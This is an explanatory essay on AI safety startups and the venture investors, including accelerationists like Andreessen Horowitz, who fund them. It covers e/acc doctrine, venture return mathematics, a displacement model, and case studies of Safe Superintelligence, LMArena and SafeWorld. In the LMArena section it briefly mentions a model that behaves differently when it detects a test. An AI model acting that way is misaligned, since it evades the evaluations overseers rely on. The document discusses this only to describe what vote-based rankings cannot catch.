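# AI safety startups, accelerationist investment and the commercial incentives on safety work

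## What safety-branded startups and accelerationist investors are

A safety-branded startup is a young company that presents AI safety as its purpose or its product. Some of these companies build highly capable AI models, while others sell tools and tests for models built by others. They raise money from the same investors as the rest of the AI industry, and a few of those investors publicly argue that AI should advance as fast as possible. Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian investment firm that takes this view, has invested in Safe Superintelligence, a company whose stated purpose is to build safe superintelligence. This raises the question of whether such an investment makes anything safer.

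An investment may not even give the company any money, since a buyer of existing shares pays their previous owner. If the company does receive the money, the investment's effect depends on how the company spends it and on what the investor would otherwise have bought.

### What accelerationists believe

The current form of accelerationism dates from May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user named Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the transcript of an online conversation, Jezos says the founders "decided to troll them a bit". Dodds' *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* reports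 that Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) sets out the theory behind the joke. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and copy itself. On this account, life is one result, and intelligence is a faster version of the same process. Companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to whichever of them proves useful, is itself "a form of intelligence". The policy argument relies on Fisher's theorem in population genetics, under which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The paper argues that regulators suppress variance because they want a simpler system to steer, and that they steer it with models far cruder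 than the economy, so society should leave the market to find the uses of a new technology. It adds that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life.

The physics supports this argument less than it seems to. Dodds describes England's theory as contested, and even if it is right, a tendency of the universe does not determine what people ought to want. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because decomposition is good for the nutrient cycle. Fisher's theorem does not determine what people ought to want either, because fitness means success at reproducing, and a firm or a machine can be very good at growing without being good for anyone. The complaint about regulators' crude models does not depend on physics, and it is the part of the argument that investors have taken up.

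In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) makes an economic case for accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He thinks markets should direct that technology, because buyers and sellers know things that no planner can know, and sellers who fail their buyers must change or leave the market. He cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, while the other 98% goes to society. He also makes a moral argument that any slowing of AI causes deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes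 and pandemics, and he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder".

Much of this is hard to dismiss. Delaying a good medicine by a year does kill people, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. But the 98% figure measures only the benefits that innovators fail to capture, not the harms they impose on others. A technology could score well on Nordhaus's measure and still carry a small chance of a disaster large enough to cancel the gain. Andreessen does not try to estimate that chance. He lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names used by what he sees as a six-decade campaign of demoralisation against technology.

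### Which investors hold the doctrine

An accelerationist investor publicly argues for developing AI as fast as possible and opposes most rules that would slow it. Andreessen Horowitz is the clearest example. Its co-founder's manifesto lists the accounts of Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints", and on 1 January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a recorded conversation about the text. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policies the "#1 threat" to startups. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments, reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a US political fund that may spend without limit on elections) and successfully pushed for an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

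Others use the label for a milder view. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, told Dodds that progress creates the resources to repair any damage it does, but he also worries about short-term job losses in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia.

Most investors in AI hold no doctrine of this kind and simply want a return. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, counted $412.7 billion of venture investment in the United States in the first half of 2026, of which AI companies received 86%. Expected profit explains that share far better than ideology does. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told Dodds that competitive pressure is the best approximate explanation of the major events in AI, and that ideologies "don't really matter that much". If he is right, accelerationist investors and those with no doctrine will often buy the same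 shares and differ mainly in what they lobby for.

### How venture capital works

Venture capital is money for young companies too risky for a bank loan. A venture firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy people, and uses it to buy stakes in startups. The fund typically lasts ten years. *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a recent example. Five firms raised 73.1% of all new venture commitments in the first quarter of 2026 (PitchBook, 2026), so the opinions of a few dozen partners can have wide influence.

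Startups raise money in rounds, each time issuing new shares at a price based on a valuation agreed with investors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026 at a "pre-money" valuation of $900 billion. Adding the new money gives a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, and if everyone had paid that price, the new investors would own a little under 7% of the company. PitchBook warns against taking such figures at face value. Investors had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier, so that amount must be subtracted to find how much new money the round added. The post-money valuation also reflects the highest price in the round, which not every investor pays.

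Most startups return little or nothing, and a few return enormous multiples. A rough mathematical description comes from *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023), which fits early-stage returns to a power law with an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times the sum invested. Under that curve the chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost is 0.35/x raised to the power 1.05. About one investment in three then beats its cost, about 3% return more than ten times, and about half of one per cent return more than fifty times. (The fit is too kind at the bottom, where most losing investments return zero, and it sets no ceiling at the top.)

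Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 30 companies. On these odds, some 20 lose money and perhaps one returns more than tenfold. To triple its investors' $300 million, the fund must get back $900 million, which modest successes alone will not produce. Actual funds show a similar pattern. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) reports that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns in data from Horsley Bridge, a firm that has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. The best funds lost money on individual companies more often than good funds did, but their big wins were larger, returning close to 70 times the investment, compared with around 20 times for good funds.

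A venture fund needs companies that might become gigantic, so a firm that could reliably make a decent profit by testing AI systems is a poor investment for it. A founder started the online discussion *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* after finding few areas outside cybersecurity and model evaluation that combined important safety work with a big enough market.

Investors also seem unable to tell in advance which company will become very large. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) used data on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. It replaced each investor's deals with random ones from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real portfolios held no more big successes than the random ones. The study had no data on cash returns, so it measured success indirectly, by comparing the size of each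 company's next funding round with the size of the current one. Still, if picking is this hard, an investor has good reason to back many different companies, and backing a safety company among them reveals little about the investor's opinion of safety.

Investors get their money out through an "exit". Either a larger company buys the startup, as SpaceX has agreed to do with the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange, where its early backers can sell to the public. Anthropic took the second route, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The company was selling about 956 million new shares, worth some $79 billion before fees. Existing holders were selling about 24 million more and received the roughly $2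 billion for those. Anyone who bought shares on the exchange the next day also paid another shareholder, not the company. Such purchases don't fund research directly, but they can still help a company by supporting the price at which it next issues shares.

### Two kinds of company under one label

Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside a model, is a safety vendor, a company that sells safety products and does not train frontier models. Both can truthfully tell investors that they work on AI safety, but they use investment differently. A frontier developer needs vast computing power to build the systems whose dangers it studies, so money invested in it may fund safety research, a more powerful model, or both. A vendor spends investment on its product, though it may be unclear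 whether that product matters for safety.

People who care about the risks disagree about which companies belong in which group. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* one commenter listed Goodfire and Gray Swan, a company that works on models' resistance to manipulation, as helpful, and put Anthropic under "neutral / debatable". Another held that every general-purpose frontier company so far had done net harm, including those founded by safety-minded people. Frontier developers also raise so much money that they make up most of any total for "investment in AI safety" that includes them. Anthropic's $65 billion round alone was larger than the $51.4 billion raised in all US venture deals under $100 million in the first half of 2026.

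Which safety products a vendor can sell depends on who is harmed when AI goes wrong. A bank that buys an AI agent will pay to stop it leaking customers' records, because the bank would bear much of the loss. If the underlying model helps a stranger build a weapon, the victims had no part in the sale, and neither buyer nor seller had a financial reason to consider their loss. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on people outside the sale and is missing from the price. Johnston describes it in companies in the Andreessen Horowitz portfolio: "The firms profited, and the public paid the costs."

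Directors of a public benefit corporation have some room to take such harms into account. This is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and describes its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. However, the duty to balance does not require directors to put the purpose first. Shareholders still expect a profit, and directors may reasonably disagree about how much of it to give up for the purpose.

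### Three claims

The case for selling safety to investors, accelerationists included, combines three claims that people often run together.

One argument for safety startups taking accelerationist investment is that it redirects money that would have sped up AI into making it safer. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a founder hoped for something close to this, a company that would bring more money into the field and use it to hire safety researchers. The argument depends on what the investor would have funded instead, which nobody observes. It also fails if the safety company uses the money to speed up AI.

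Another claim is that the market pays for the safety that matters. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone" and has to become part of the AI economy. He now runs the Safe AI Fund, which backs companies on that theory. Its holdings include Lucid Computing, which proves to customers where in the world their AI computation takes place, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. Customers plausibly want both, but it is much less clear whether they will also pay to prevent harm to third parties. A commenter in the founders' discussion asked who the target customer is and why they buy.

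Finally, Ralston argues that profit and safety converge as an industry matures. His examples are aviation, where decades of safety work persuaded people to fly without worrying, and cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that lets the internet economy grow. On this view, even accelerationists need safety companies, because customers will not adopt AI they distrust. The argument is strongest for failures that customers can see and connect to a product. Ralston acknowledges that backers of safety startups "are chasing returns" and that the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and call for public investment and international cooperation.

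## Whether money invested in a safety company is taken from faster AI development

Defenders of safety startups hope for two kinds of displacement. An investor with little interest in safety might buy shares in a safety company, leaving less to invest in companies that ignore safety. Alternatively, an investor who worries about AI might buy into a frontier developer, taking the place of a less worried investor. The second kind would leave the developer with the same amount of money.

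AE Studio, a software consultancy that also researches alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), hopes to change which companies receive money. Its post *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) argues that businesses may be able to raise sums that nonprofits cannot, and that successful ones will produce rich, safety-minded employees who fund other projects. It answers the objection that such companies also speed up AI by saying they "might draw capital and talent" away from companies that would ignore alignment. It claims only that the net effect "will not obviously be an increase in capabilities progress" (progress in what AI systems can do). The post adds that so many more people in the industry work on capabilities than on alignment that a safety startup's accidental contribution to capabilities would be negligible.

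If the industry is too big for a safety startup to speed up, it is also too big for one to slow down by taking its investors. In the comments, one of the post's co-authors used a different comparison, guessing that voluntary restraint by safety-minded people slows capabilities by at most 5% and probably halves progress on safety. If those guesses are right, founding more safety companies is worthwhile even if they divert no investment from capabilities, but the co-author conceded that the counterfactuals are hard to estimate.

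Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, describes his aim as an investor in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, backed DeepMind early and sat on its board, and led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed", because Anthropic and other developers he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, although people inside them were privately worried. He was judging his influence over the companies, not whose money he had displaced. He had also had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He was glad to see a safety-focused company but called it "proliferation", because one more competitor could make everyone move faster.

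Tallinn's version has a further difficulty. A less careful venture firm that loses its place in a funding round to a careful investor still has its fund to invest, and it will probably choose another AI company. In that case, the careful investor's money increases the total invested in the AI industry.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows when a safety company reduces spending on capabilities. Suppose it raises a sum R, spends a share s on safety and spends the rest on capabilities. Investors would otherwise have put a share d of R into other AI projects, which spend a share c of their money on capabilities and the rest on safety. The remainder of R is new to the field. The company adds R(1 − s) to capability spending, while the projects that lose investment cut theirs by Rdc. Treating safety spending in the same way gives:

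- Change in capability spending = R[(1 − s) − dc]
- Change in safety spending = R[s − d(1 − c)]

The two changes add up to R(1 − d), which is the new money.

This example compares a safety vendor that spends 80% of its money on safety with a frontier developer that spends 10%, using R = $100 million and c = 0.9. These numbers are invented, and nobody can observe d directly.

| Displaced share (d) | Vendor: capabilities | Vendor: safety | Developer: capabilities | Developer: safety |
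|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$20m | +$80m | +$90m | +$10m |
| 0.3 | −$7m | +$77m | +$63m | +$7m |
| 0.6 | −$34m | +$74m | +$36m | +$4m |
| 1 | −$70m | +$70m | $0 | $0 |

The investment leaves capability spending unchanged when d = (1 − s)/c. The vendor reaches this break-even point when 22% of its money comes from other AI projects. The developer reaches it only when all of its money does, because it spends its money the same way as the projects it replaces. A developer that spends a smaller share on safety than those projects can never reach it, because d cannot exceed 1. For a frontier developer, then, the redirection argument holds only if the displaced share is very high and the safety budget is unusually large.

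At d = 0.3 the developer still adds $7 million to safety, and someone who thinks like AE Studio's co-author might consider that worth the added capability spending. If the world spent $500 million a year on safety and $500 billion on capabilities, safety spending would grow by 1.4% and capability spending by about 0.013%. But some safety research takes years however much money it gets, and faster capability progress leaves less time for it. The absolute sums also become large at the frontier, where the same invented proportions applied to Anthropic's $65 billion round of 2026 would add about $41 billion to capabilities.

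The model leaves out people, who may be harder to replace than money. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* points out that many people who want to help have skills suited to an ordinary company rather than independent research, so without safety companies they may end up working on capabilities. This could count considerably in favour of vendors. The effect is less certain for a safety-branded frontier developer, because its reputation may attract gifted people who would have refused to work for any other frontier developer.

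The calculation also leaves out demand. A product that stops AI agents from leaking customers' records makes agents easier to sell, so even the vendor's safety spending may bring money into AI. A safety company that makes its investors rich will also encourage others to invest in AI. Even a fairly small effect of this kind can reverse the result. Suppose that each $100 million the vendor raises brings a further $10 million into the industry, and that 90% of the further money goes to capabilities. At d = 0.3, the vendor's $7 million reduction in capability spending becomes a $2 million increase, and its break-even point rises from 22% to 32%.

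### Whether the pool of capital is fixed

Over a decade, the sum investors have for AI is not fixed, so a dollar invested in a safety company need not come out of another AI project. Venture firms invested under $40 billion worldwide in 2009 and over $250 billion in 2019, according to *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021). PitchBook's total for the United States alone in the first half of 2026 is larger than the worldwide figure for 2019.

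*What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?* (Gompers and Lerner, 1998) treats the expected return as the price of venture capital. Investors can choose among many assets with similar returns for similar risk, so in theory a slightly better return on startups should attract a lot of money from elsewhere. When more promising companies appear, the amount of venture capital should therefore rise a lot and the expected return only a little.

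Gompers and Lerner studied US venture funds up to 1994 and found that cuts in capital gains tax were associated with larger commitments, even from investors who paid no such tax. The cuts gave these investors, such as tax-exempt pension funds, no direct reason to invest more. Gompers and Lerner conclude that the cuts worked by encouraging employees to quit and start companies, since founders earn mostly capital gains. If more founders bring in more money, a new safety startup probably gets part of its funding from outside the existing pool, and d is well below 1.

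The supply of venture capital can still be limited. Many American pension funds once avoided it because their managers had to invest as a "prudent man" would, and a startup looked imprudent. Startups had to compete for the remaining investors' money, so displacement would have been high until 1979, when the Department of Labor ruled that managers could consider the whole portfolio, which made a small, risky holding acceptable.

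Whether investment in a safety company leaves less for other startups also depends on the period considered. Gompers and Lerner (2003) argue in *Short-Term America Revisited?* that the supply of venture capital may be almost fixed over months or even a few years. Venture funds raise money only every two or three years. New partners learn the work by apprenticeship, so good firms resist growing fast, and a university endowment that decides to invest more may wait years to do it. Investors are also slow to withdraw. After the stock market fell in 1987, many wanted to cut back, yet the flow into venture funds kept rising until the last quarter of 1989. A partner who backs a safety company this spring therefore has less for other startups this autumn, but over five or ten years the fund's investors can give it more.

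When the supply of money does adjust, it often overshoots. Nineteen disk-drive companies received venture funding in the early 1980s, and two-thirds of the investments came in 1982 and 1983, while the shares of computer hardware companies were rising sharply. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk-drive company lost 68% of its value. If AI safety became fashionable, it could likewise attract more money than there are good projects to spend it on.

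Plentiful money also changes how projects are affected when investment goes elsewhere. *Money chasing deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) found that valuations of new investments rise when money flows into venture funds. Better startups could explain this by attracting both more money and higher prices, so the authors also used flows into buyout funds, which mostly buy established companies, to isolate the effect of investors' appetite. Valuations still rose with the flow of money. The effect was strongest in the states with the most venture activity, and the changes in valuation appeared unrelated to how well the companies eventually did. The authors think investors were bidding against each other for a limited number of attractive deals.

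In a market like that, an investor who leaves may lower the price of a project without stopping it. For example, a startup might plan to raise $100 million at a pre-money valuation of $900 million, but its main investor leaves to back a safety company. If another investor steps in at $850 million, the founders give up 10.5% of their company instead of 10%, and the startup still gets its $100 million. In the model, d therefore has to measure what the other projects actually lose, which may be much less than the investor would have put in. The difference is likely to be largest in a boom.

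### What research on ethical investing found

People who avoid shares in oil or tobacco companies have a similar hope, which economists have studied for much longer. Selling existing shares takes no money out of the company, but if the share price falls, the company may have to offer investors a higher return, known as its cost of capital, when it next raises money.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) finds that ethical investors have a tiny effect on the cost of capital of the companies they avoid. The paper derives a formula in which the effect depends on how much capital ethical investors hold, what fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. In the United States, ethical investors hold under 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares move closely with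 the others, so other investors need very little inducement to swap one for the other. With these figures, the avoided companies' cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points), or $44,000 a year on a billion dollars of capital. Ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. The paper also finds that entering or leaving the index followed by the largest social index fund had little effect on companies' share prices.

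These results concern large portfolios of listed shares, and a young company selling new shares is in a different position. Berk and van Binsbergen expect direct funding to do much more, as long as it goes to projects that would otherwise lose money. They argue that a profitable project would have found another backer. By this reasoning, a venture firm that backs a safety company purely for profit has usually replaced another investor. But this depends on investors being able to recognise a profitable company. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen's comparison with random portfolios suggests that they often cannot, so some promising safety startups probably go unfunded.

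Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. An entrepreneur can choose a clean technology or a dirty one that costs less, and profit-seeking investors will fund either. A fund that only prefers to hold clean companies buys those that would have been clean anyway, so it loses no return and changes nothing. To have an effect, a fund must compare the harm a company would do with and without its money, and accept a lower return to reduce that harm.

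In a hypothetical example, an entrepreneur chooses between a dirty and a clean technology, each of which brings in $130. The dirty one costs $100 and does $40 of harm to outsiders, while the clean one costs $110 and does $10 of harm. The entrepreneur therefore earns $30 from the dirty technology and $20 from the clean one. A fund that covers the $10 difference prevents $30 of harm, but no investor seeking a full return would cover it. Similarly, an investor might accept a lower return so that a frontier AI developer could test a model for longer before release, though accelerationist investors are unlikely to do so.

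The same research contains a better argument for taking their money. Oehmke and Opp show that when a clean company is short of funds, society does best with both kinds of investor present, because a small subsidy from the ethical fund can support a larger project that ordinary investors mostly pay for. Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, find that when investors compete to own socially valuable companies, a company can sometimes do more good by raising its profits than by directly raising its social value. One plausible reason is that a profitable company can raise money from ordinary investors, leaving scarce ethical money for work that will never be profitable. Andreessen Horowitz's funding of a safety vendor might similarly free a donor's grant for unprofitable research, but this helps only if the donor would otherwise have funded the vendor and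 then spends the money on other safety work.

Withholding investment from harmful companies can also backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output change when capital becomes cheaper or more expensive. The dirtiest of their five groups of companies emitted on average 261 times as much as the cleanest. They used three tests to separate the effect of the cost of capital from that of other business conditions. The first estimated the cost of capital directly, the second looked at heavily indebted companies when conditions in their industry changed, and the third used changes in investors' demand for dividends, since higher demand makes capital cheaper for companies that pay large ones. In all three, dirty companies became dirtier when capital was expensive and cleaner when it was cheap, while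 clean companies hardly changed.

Hartzmark and Shue suggest that companies short of capital put off cleaner methods because these cost money now and pay it back slowly. Clean companies barely respond because they have little left to clean up. Travelers, an insurer, emits about one ton of carbon per million dollars of revenue, while Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier, emits about 1,000 tons.

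Much safety research also costs money now and pays back late, if at all, so a frontier developer short of capital might cut it early. But the comparison with pollution is weaker for the redirection argument, which is about the total amount of AI development. Hartzmark and Shue accept that total emissions fall if capital becomes expensive enough, because the company shrinks. Someone who wants less AI development should therefore still want money for capability projects to be scarce, even at some loss of safety in whatever those projects go on to build. Safety vendors also differ from insurers, because a frontier developer may use a vendor's tools on its own models, while Travelers cannot reduce the pollution from Martin Marietta's cement.

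### The dispute over Anthropic's first round

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has drawn the criticism that someone who fears AI should not fund it. In an online discussion, he answered that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He added that it is a kind of hedge, because his shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work most needs money.

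The sums could be very large. The first round valued Anthropic at about $1 billion, and the company listed in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion. Even if later share issues had diluted an early stake by two-thirds, $1 million invested in that round would have become about $500 million. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said those figures left out about half of his giving.

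Investors have to sell their shares before they can use the gains to fund research, though, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Tallinn agreed that this limited his giving and that his policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's listing should make selling easier for its early backers, but this comes more than five years after they invested, and grants made in 2027 will be too late for research that was needed in 2023.

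Tallinn's claim that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway is plausible. If it is true, he bears much less of the blame for what the company built, but his money also barely changed what it could spend on safety or anything else. He took a stake that another investor would have held. That could still matter if owners influence the company, and Tallinn believed the founders did not want venture firms' profit motive to shape their early strategy. He argued for someone he trusted to join the board instead of taking a seat himself. In 2023, however, he said that such influence had not been enough.

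Critics doubt that early investors are so easy to replace. They argue that a company's first backers invest before its success is obvious, and that Anthropic recruited much of its early staff because of its good reputation among people worried about AI. Tallinn thought it plausible, though he was unsure, that investors like him had helped with hiring. He also accepted that the criticism has force if the decision is treated as a policy for everyone who reasons the same way. Even if one investor makes no difference, safety-minded investors who all go ahead because someone else would have invested may together supply much of what a new company needs.

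Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money and decision theory, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. He did not want to signal that the world needed another frontier developer or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough, and he suspected the company had invited people like him partly to gain their implicit endorsement. He also worried that owning shares would bias his judgement. He recalled that a separate legal vehicle would have held the shares and its manager would have cast the votes, so investing would not have given him a say.

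An endorsement can help a company even when the money behind it is trivial, so pointing out that others would have invested anyway does not answer Dai's objection. Another participant suggested investing while saying publicly that the investment was not an endorsement. A critic doubted that this works in practice, because companies can shut outspoken investors out of later rounds and shareholders stand to lose money from any regulation that lowers the company's value. By refusing to invest, Dai avoided those pressures but gave up a gain that could have funded a great deal of safety research.

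Accelerationist investors have no such research to offset the gain. Tallinn's defence of buying shares that others would have bought depends on giving the proceeds to safety work, whereas a venture firm owes most of its proceeds to its fund's investors. Gompers and Lerner point out that after a run of successful exits, those investors have to commit money faster to keep the same share of their wealth in venture capital. The profits from a safety company may therefore go into the next fund and be available to finance faster AI development.

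## What accelerationist investors have bought under the safety label

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is the best case for studying how accelerationist investment affects safety companies. The firm campaigns against most AI rules and also invests in companies that market themselves as safe or trustworthy. These include Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which is trying to build a superhuman AI; LMArena, which ranks other companies' models; and SafeWorld, which simulates robots moving among people.

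### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist at OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's *Superintelligence is within reach* set out a plan to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to avoid ordinary product cycles so that the work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI would also advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". An accelerationist can support advancing capabilities as fast as possible without changing their views. The promise to keep safety ahead is hard to hold the company to, since the founders did not explain how anyone would measure it.

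a16z joined the first funding round that September. Business Day (2024) reported that SSI, which then had ten employees, raised $1 billion to buy computing power and hire researchers. Gross said he wanted investors who "understand, respect and support our mission", which included a couple of years of research before any product. One of the investors was NFDG, a partnership that Gross himself ran with Nat Friedman. Business Day put the round down to some investors' willingness to bet on exceptional talent, at a time when interest in funding unprofitable AI research was waning. That explanation is plausible, because the company had little to show investors except its founders' records. Sequoia Capital, another backer, describes SSI on its website by repeating the company's slogan.

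SSI has raised about $8 billion in three rounds, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the second round, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the size of the third round, but Verdict cites a figure from Bloomberg.

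| Date | Sum raised | Reported valuation | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | a16z, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel, NFDG |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks (lead), Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | about $5 billion | undisclosed | Nvidia |

On paper, a dollar invested in SSI's first round was worth five or six dollars seven months later, although the company had released nothing. An investor could make a large gain on SSI without learning whether its work had improved safety.

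SSI has kept an important part of its founding promise by not rushing out a product, and in June 2025 it reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy it. Gross then left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory. But SSI has an ordinary for-profit structure, so its insulation from commercial pressure seems to depend on Sutskever's resolve and on how long the money lasts. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported an unattributed estimate that some investors, including Sequoia and Nvidia, were pressing him to show progress towards a product. Sutskever had already softened his position in November 2025, when he said that even SSI's direct route to superintelligence would probably involve a gradual release. His stated reason, that the world needs to see powerful AI, is a respectable safety argument, but a gradual release would also suit investors.

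NVIDIA (2026) announced its latest investment in SSI on 27 July 2026, along with access to its next-generation Vera Rubin computers. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes a post in which SSI wrote that the money "will let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months" and that its research was now worth scaling. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, so SSI's ideas may improve the hardware that Nvidia sells to other developers.

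Nvidia and Alphabet both had commercial reasons to invest in SSI, which is a large customer for their chips. According to Globes, SSI will probably repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* adds that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. Alphabet's 2025 investment became public the same week its cloud business announced a deal to sell SSI those chips.

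The Nvidia deal could still slow other developers a little. If Nvidia cannot make enough Vera Rubin systems to meet demand, another developer must wait for each machine that goes to SSI. Hardware is harder to replace at short notice than venture capital, so SSI may be more likely to deprive other developers of machines than of money. The delay makes the world safer only if SSI uses the machines more safely than the next company in the queue would.

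Outsiders have no means of judging Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) research. As of 26 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). Launches were rumoured in August and again in October, but none took place. The company and its partners have described the research in only a few phrases. Nvidia describes the goal as "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", and Sutskever has said the work concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

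Globes also reported speculation that SSI's model can change its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it reads a document. Some experts thought this would make the model safer. It would also make pre-release tests less informative, because the model in use would no longer be exactly the one tested. This remains guesswork because there is no model to study.

A decent argument for secrecy is that publishing a breakthrough in capabilities would help competitors. But SSI's silence also keeps any advance in safety from them, and it hides the share of its money that SSI spends on safety, the most important number in the displacement model. Even if that share were half, far above the 10% assumed earlier for a frontier developer, about 56% of SSI's funding would have to be diverted from other AI projects before the company reduced total spending on capabilities.

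### LMArena and SafeWorld

The venture firm a16z explains its investments in testing companies mostly in terms of adoption. One of these companies, LMArena, began as a research project at Berkeley and ranks AI models by users' votes on their answers. In *Investing in LMArena*, written for a16z, Anjney Midha (2025) argues that fixed tests go stale as soon as developers can see them, and that "no enterprise will bet their business on systems evaluated by their own creators". He expects great value to come from companies that make AI "boring", by which he means reliable enough to use in hospitals, courts and infrastructure. He hopes that "Arena-tested" will become a mark of approval like the Good Housekeeping seal, an American endorsement for household products.

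Midha mentions safety only in a list of areas LMArena might expand into. Votes measure which answers people like, so they can identify a model that is clumsy or unhelpful, but not one that would help a stranger build a weapon or that behaves differently when it detects a test. Still, Midha's complaint about companies that evaluate their own work is fair, and independent evaluation is worth paying for.

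a16z is an awkward owner for a neutral judge, however. Adekoya (2025), in a review of four large venture firms, reports that a16z had an early stake in OpenAI and that Midha sat on the board of Mistral AI, a French model developer. LMArena's users compare models from companies like these. Midha himself counts staying neutral under commercial pressure among the company's substantial challenges.

SafeWorld's product comes much closer to reducing a physical danger. Its customers build scenarios from past accidents, safety standards and robots' logs. The software runs a simulated robot through thousands of variations, with simulated people who react to it. In October 2026, SafeWorld announced a first round of $12.2 million, led jointly by a16z's speedrun programme and Shine Capital. Jon Lai, a partner at speedrun, said the company was building "the essential trust layer required to deploy the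 next generation of autonomous machines", and Kyle Wong, SafeWorld's chief executive, called safety "a prerequisite for adoption".

Both men are describing a way to sell more robots, but a robot that avoids warehouse workers makes them better off whatever the investors intended. Companies that are unsure how a robot will behave now cage it or limit its speed, which SafeWorld points out reduces productivity. But they would be buying simulation partly so that they could remove the cage. If simulation halved the accident rate per robot while the number of robots working beside people tripled, accidents would rise by half. They might rise further if companies removed the cages without any simulation, which is the better comparison for anyone who thinks companies will deploy the robots regardless.

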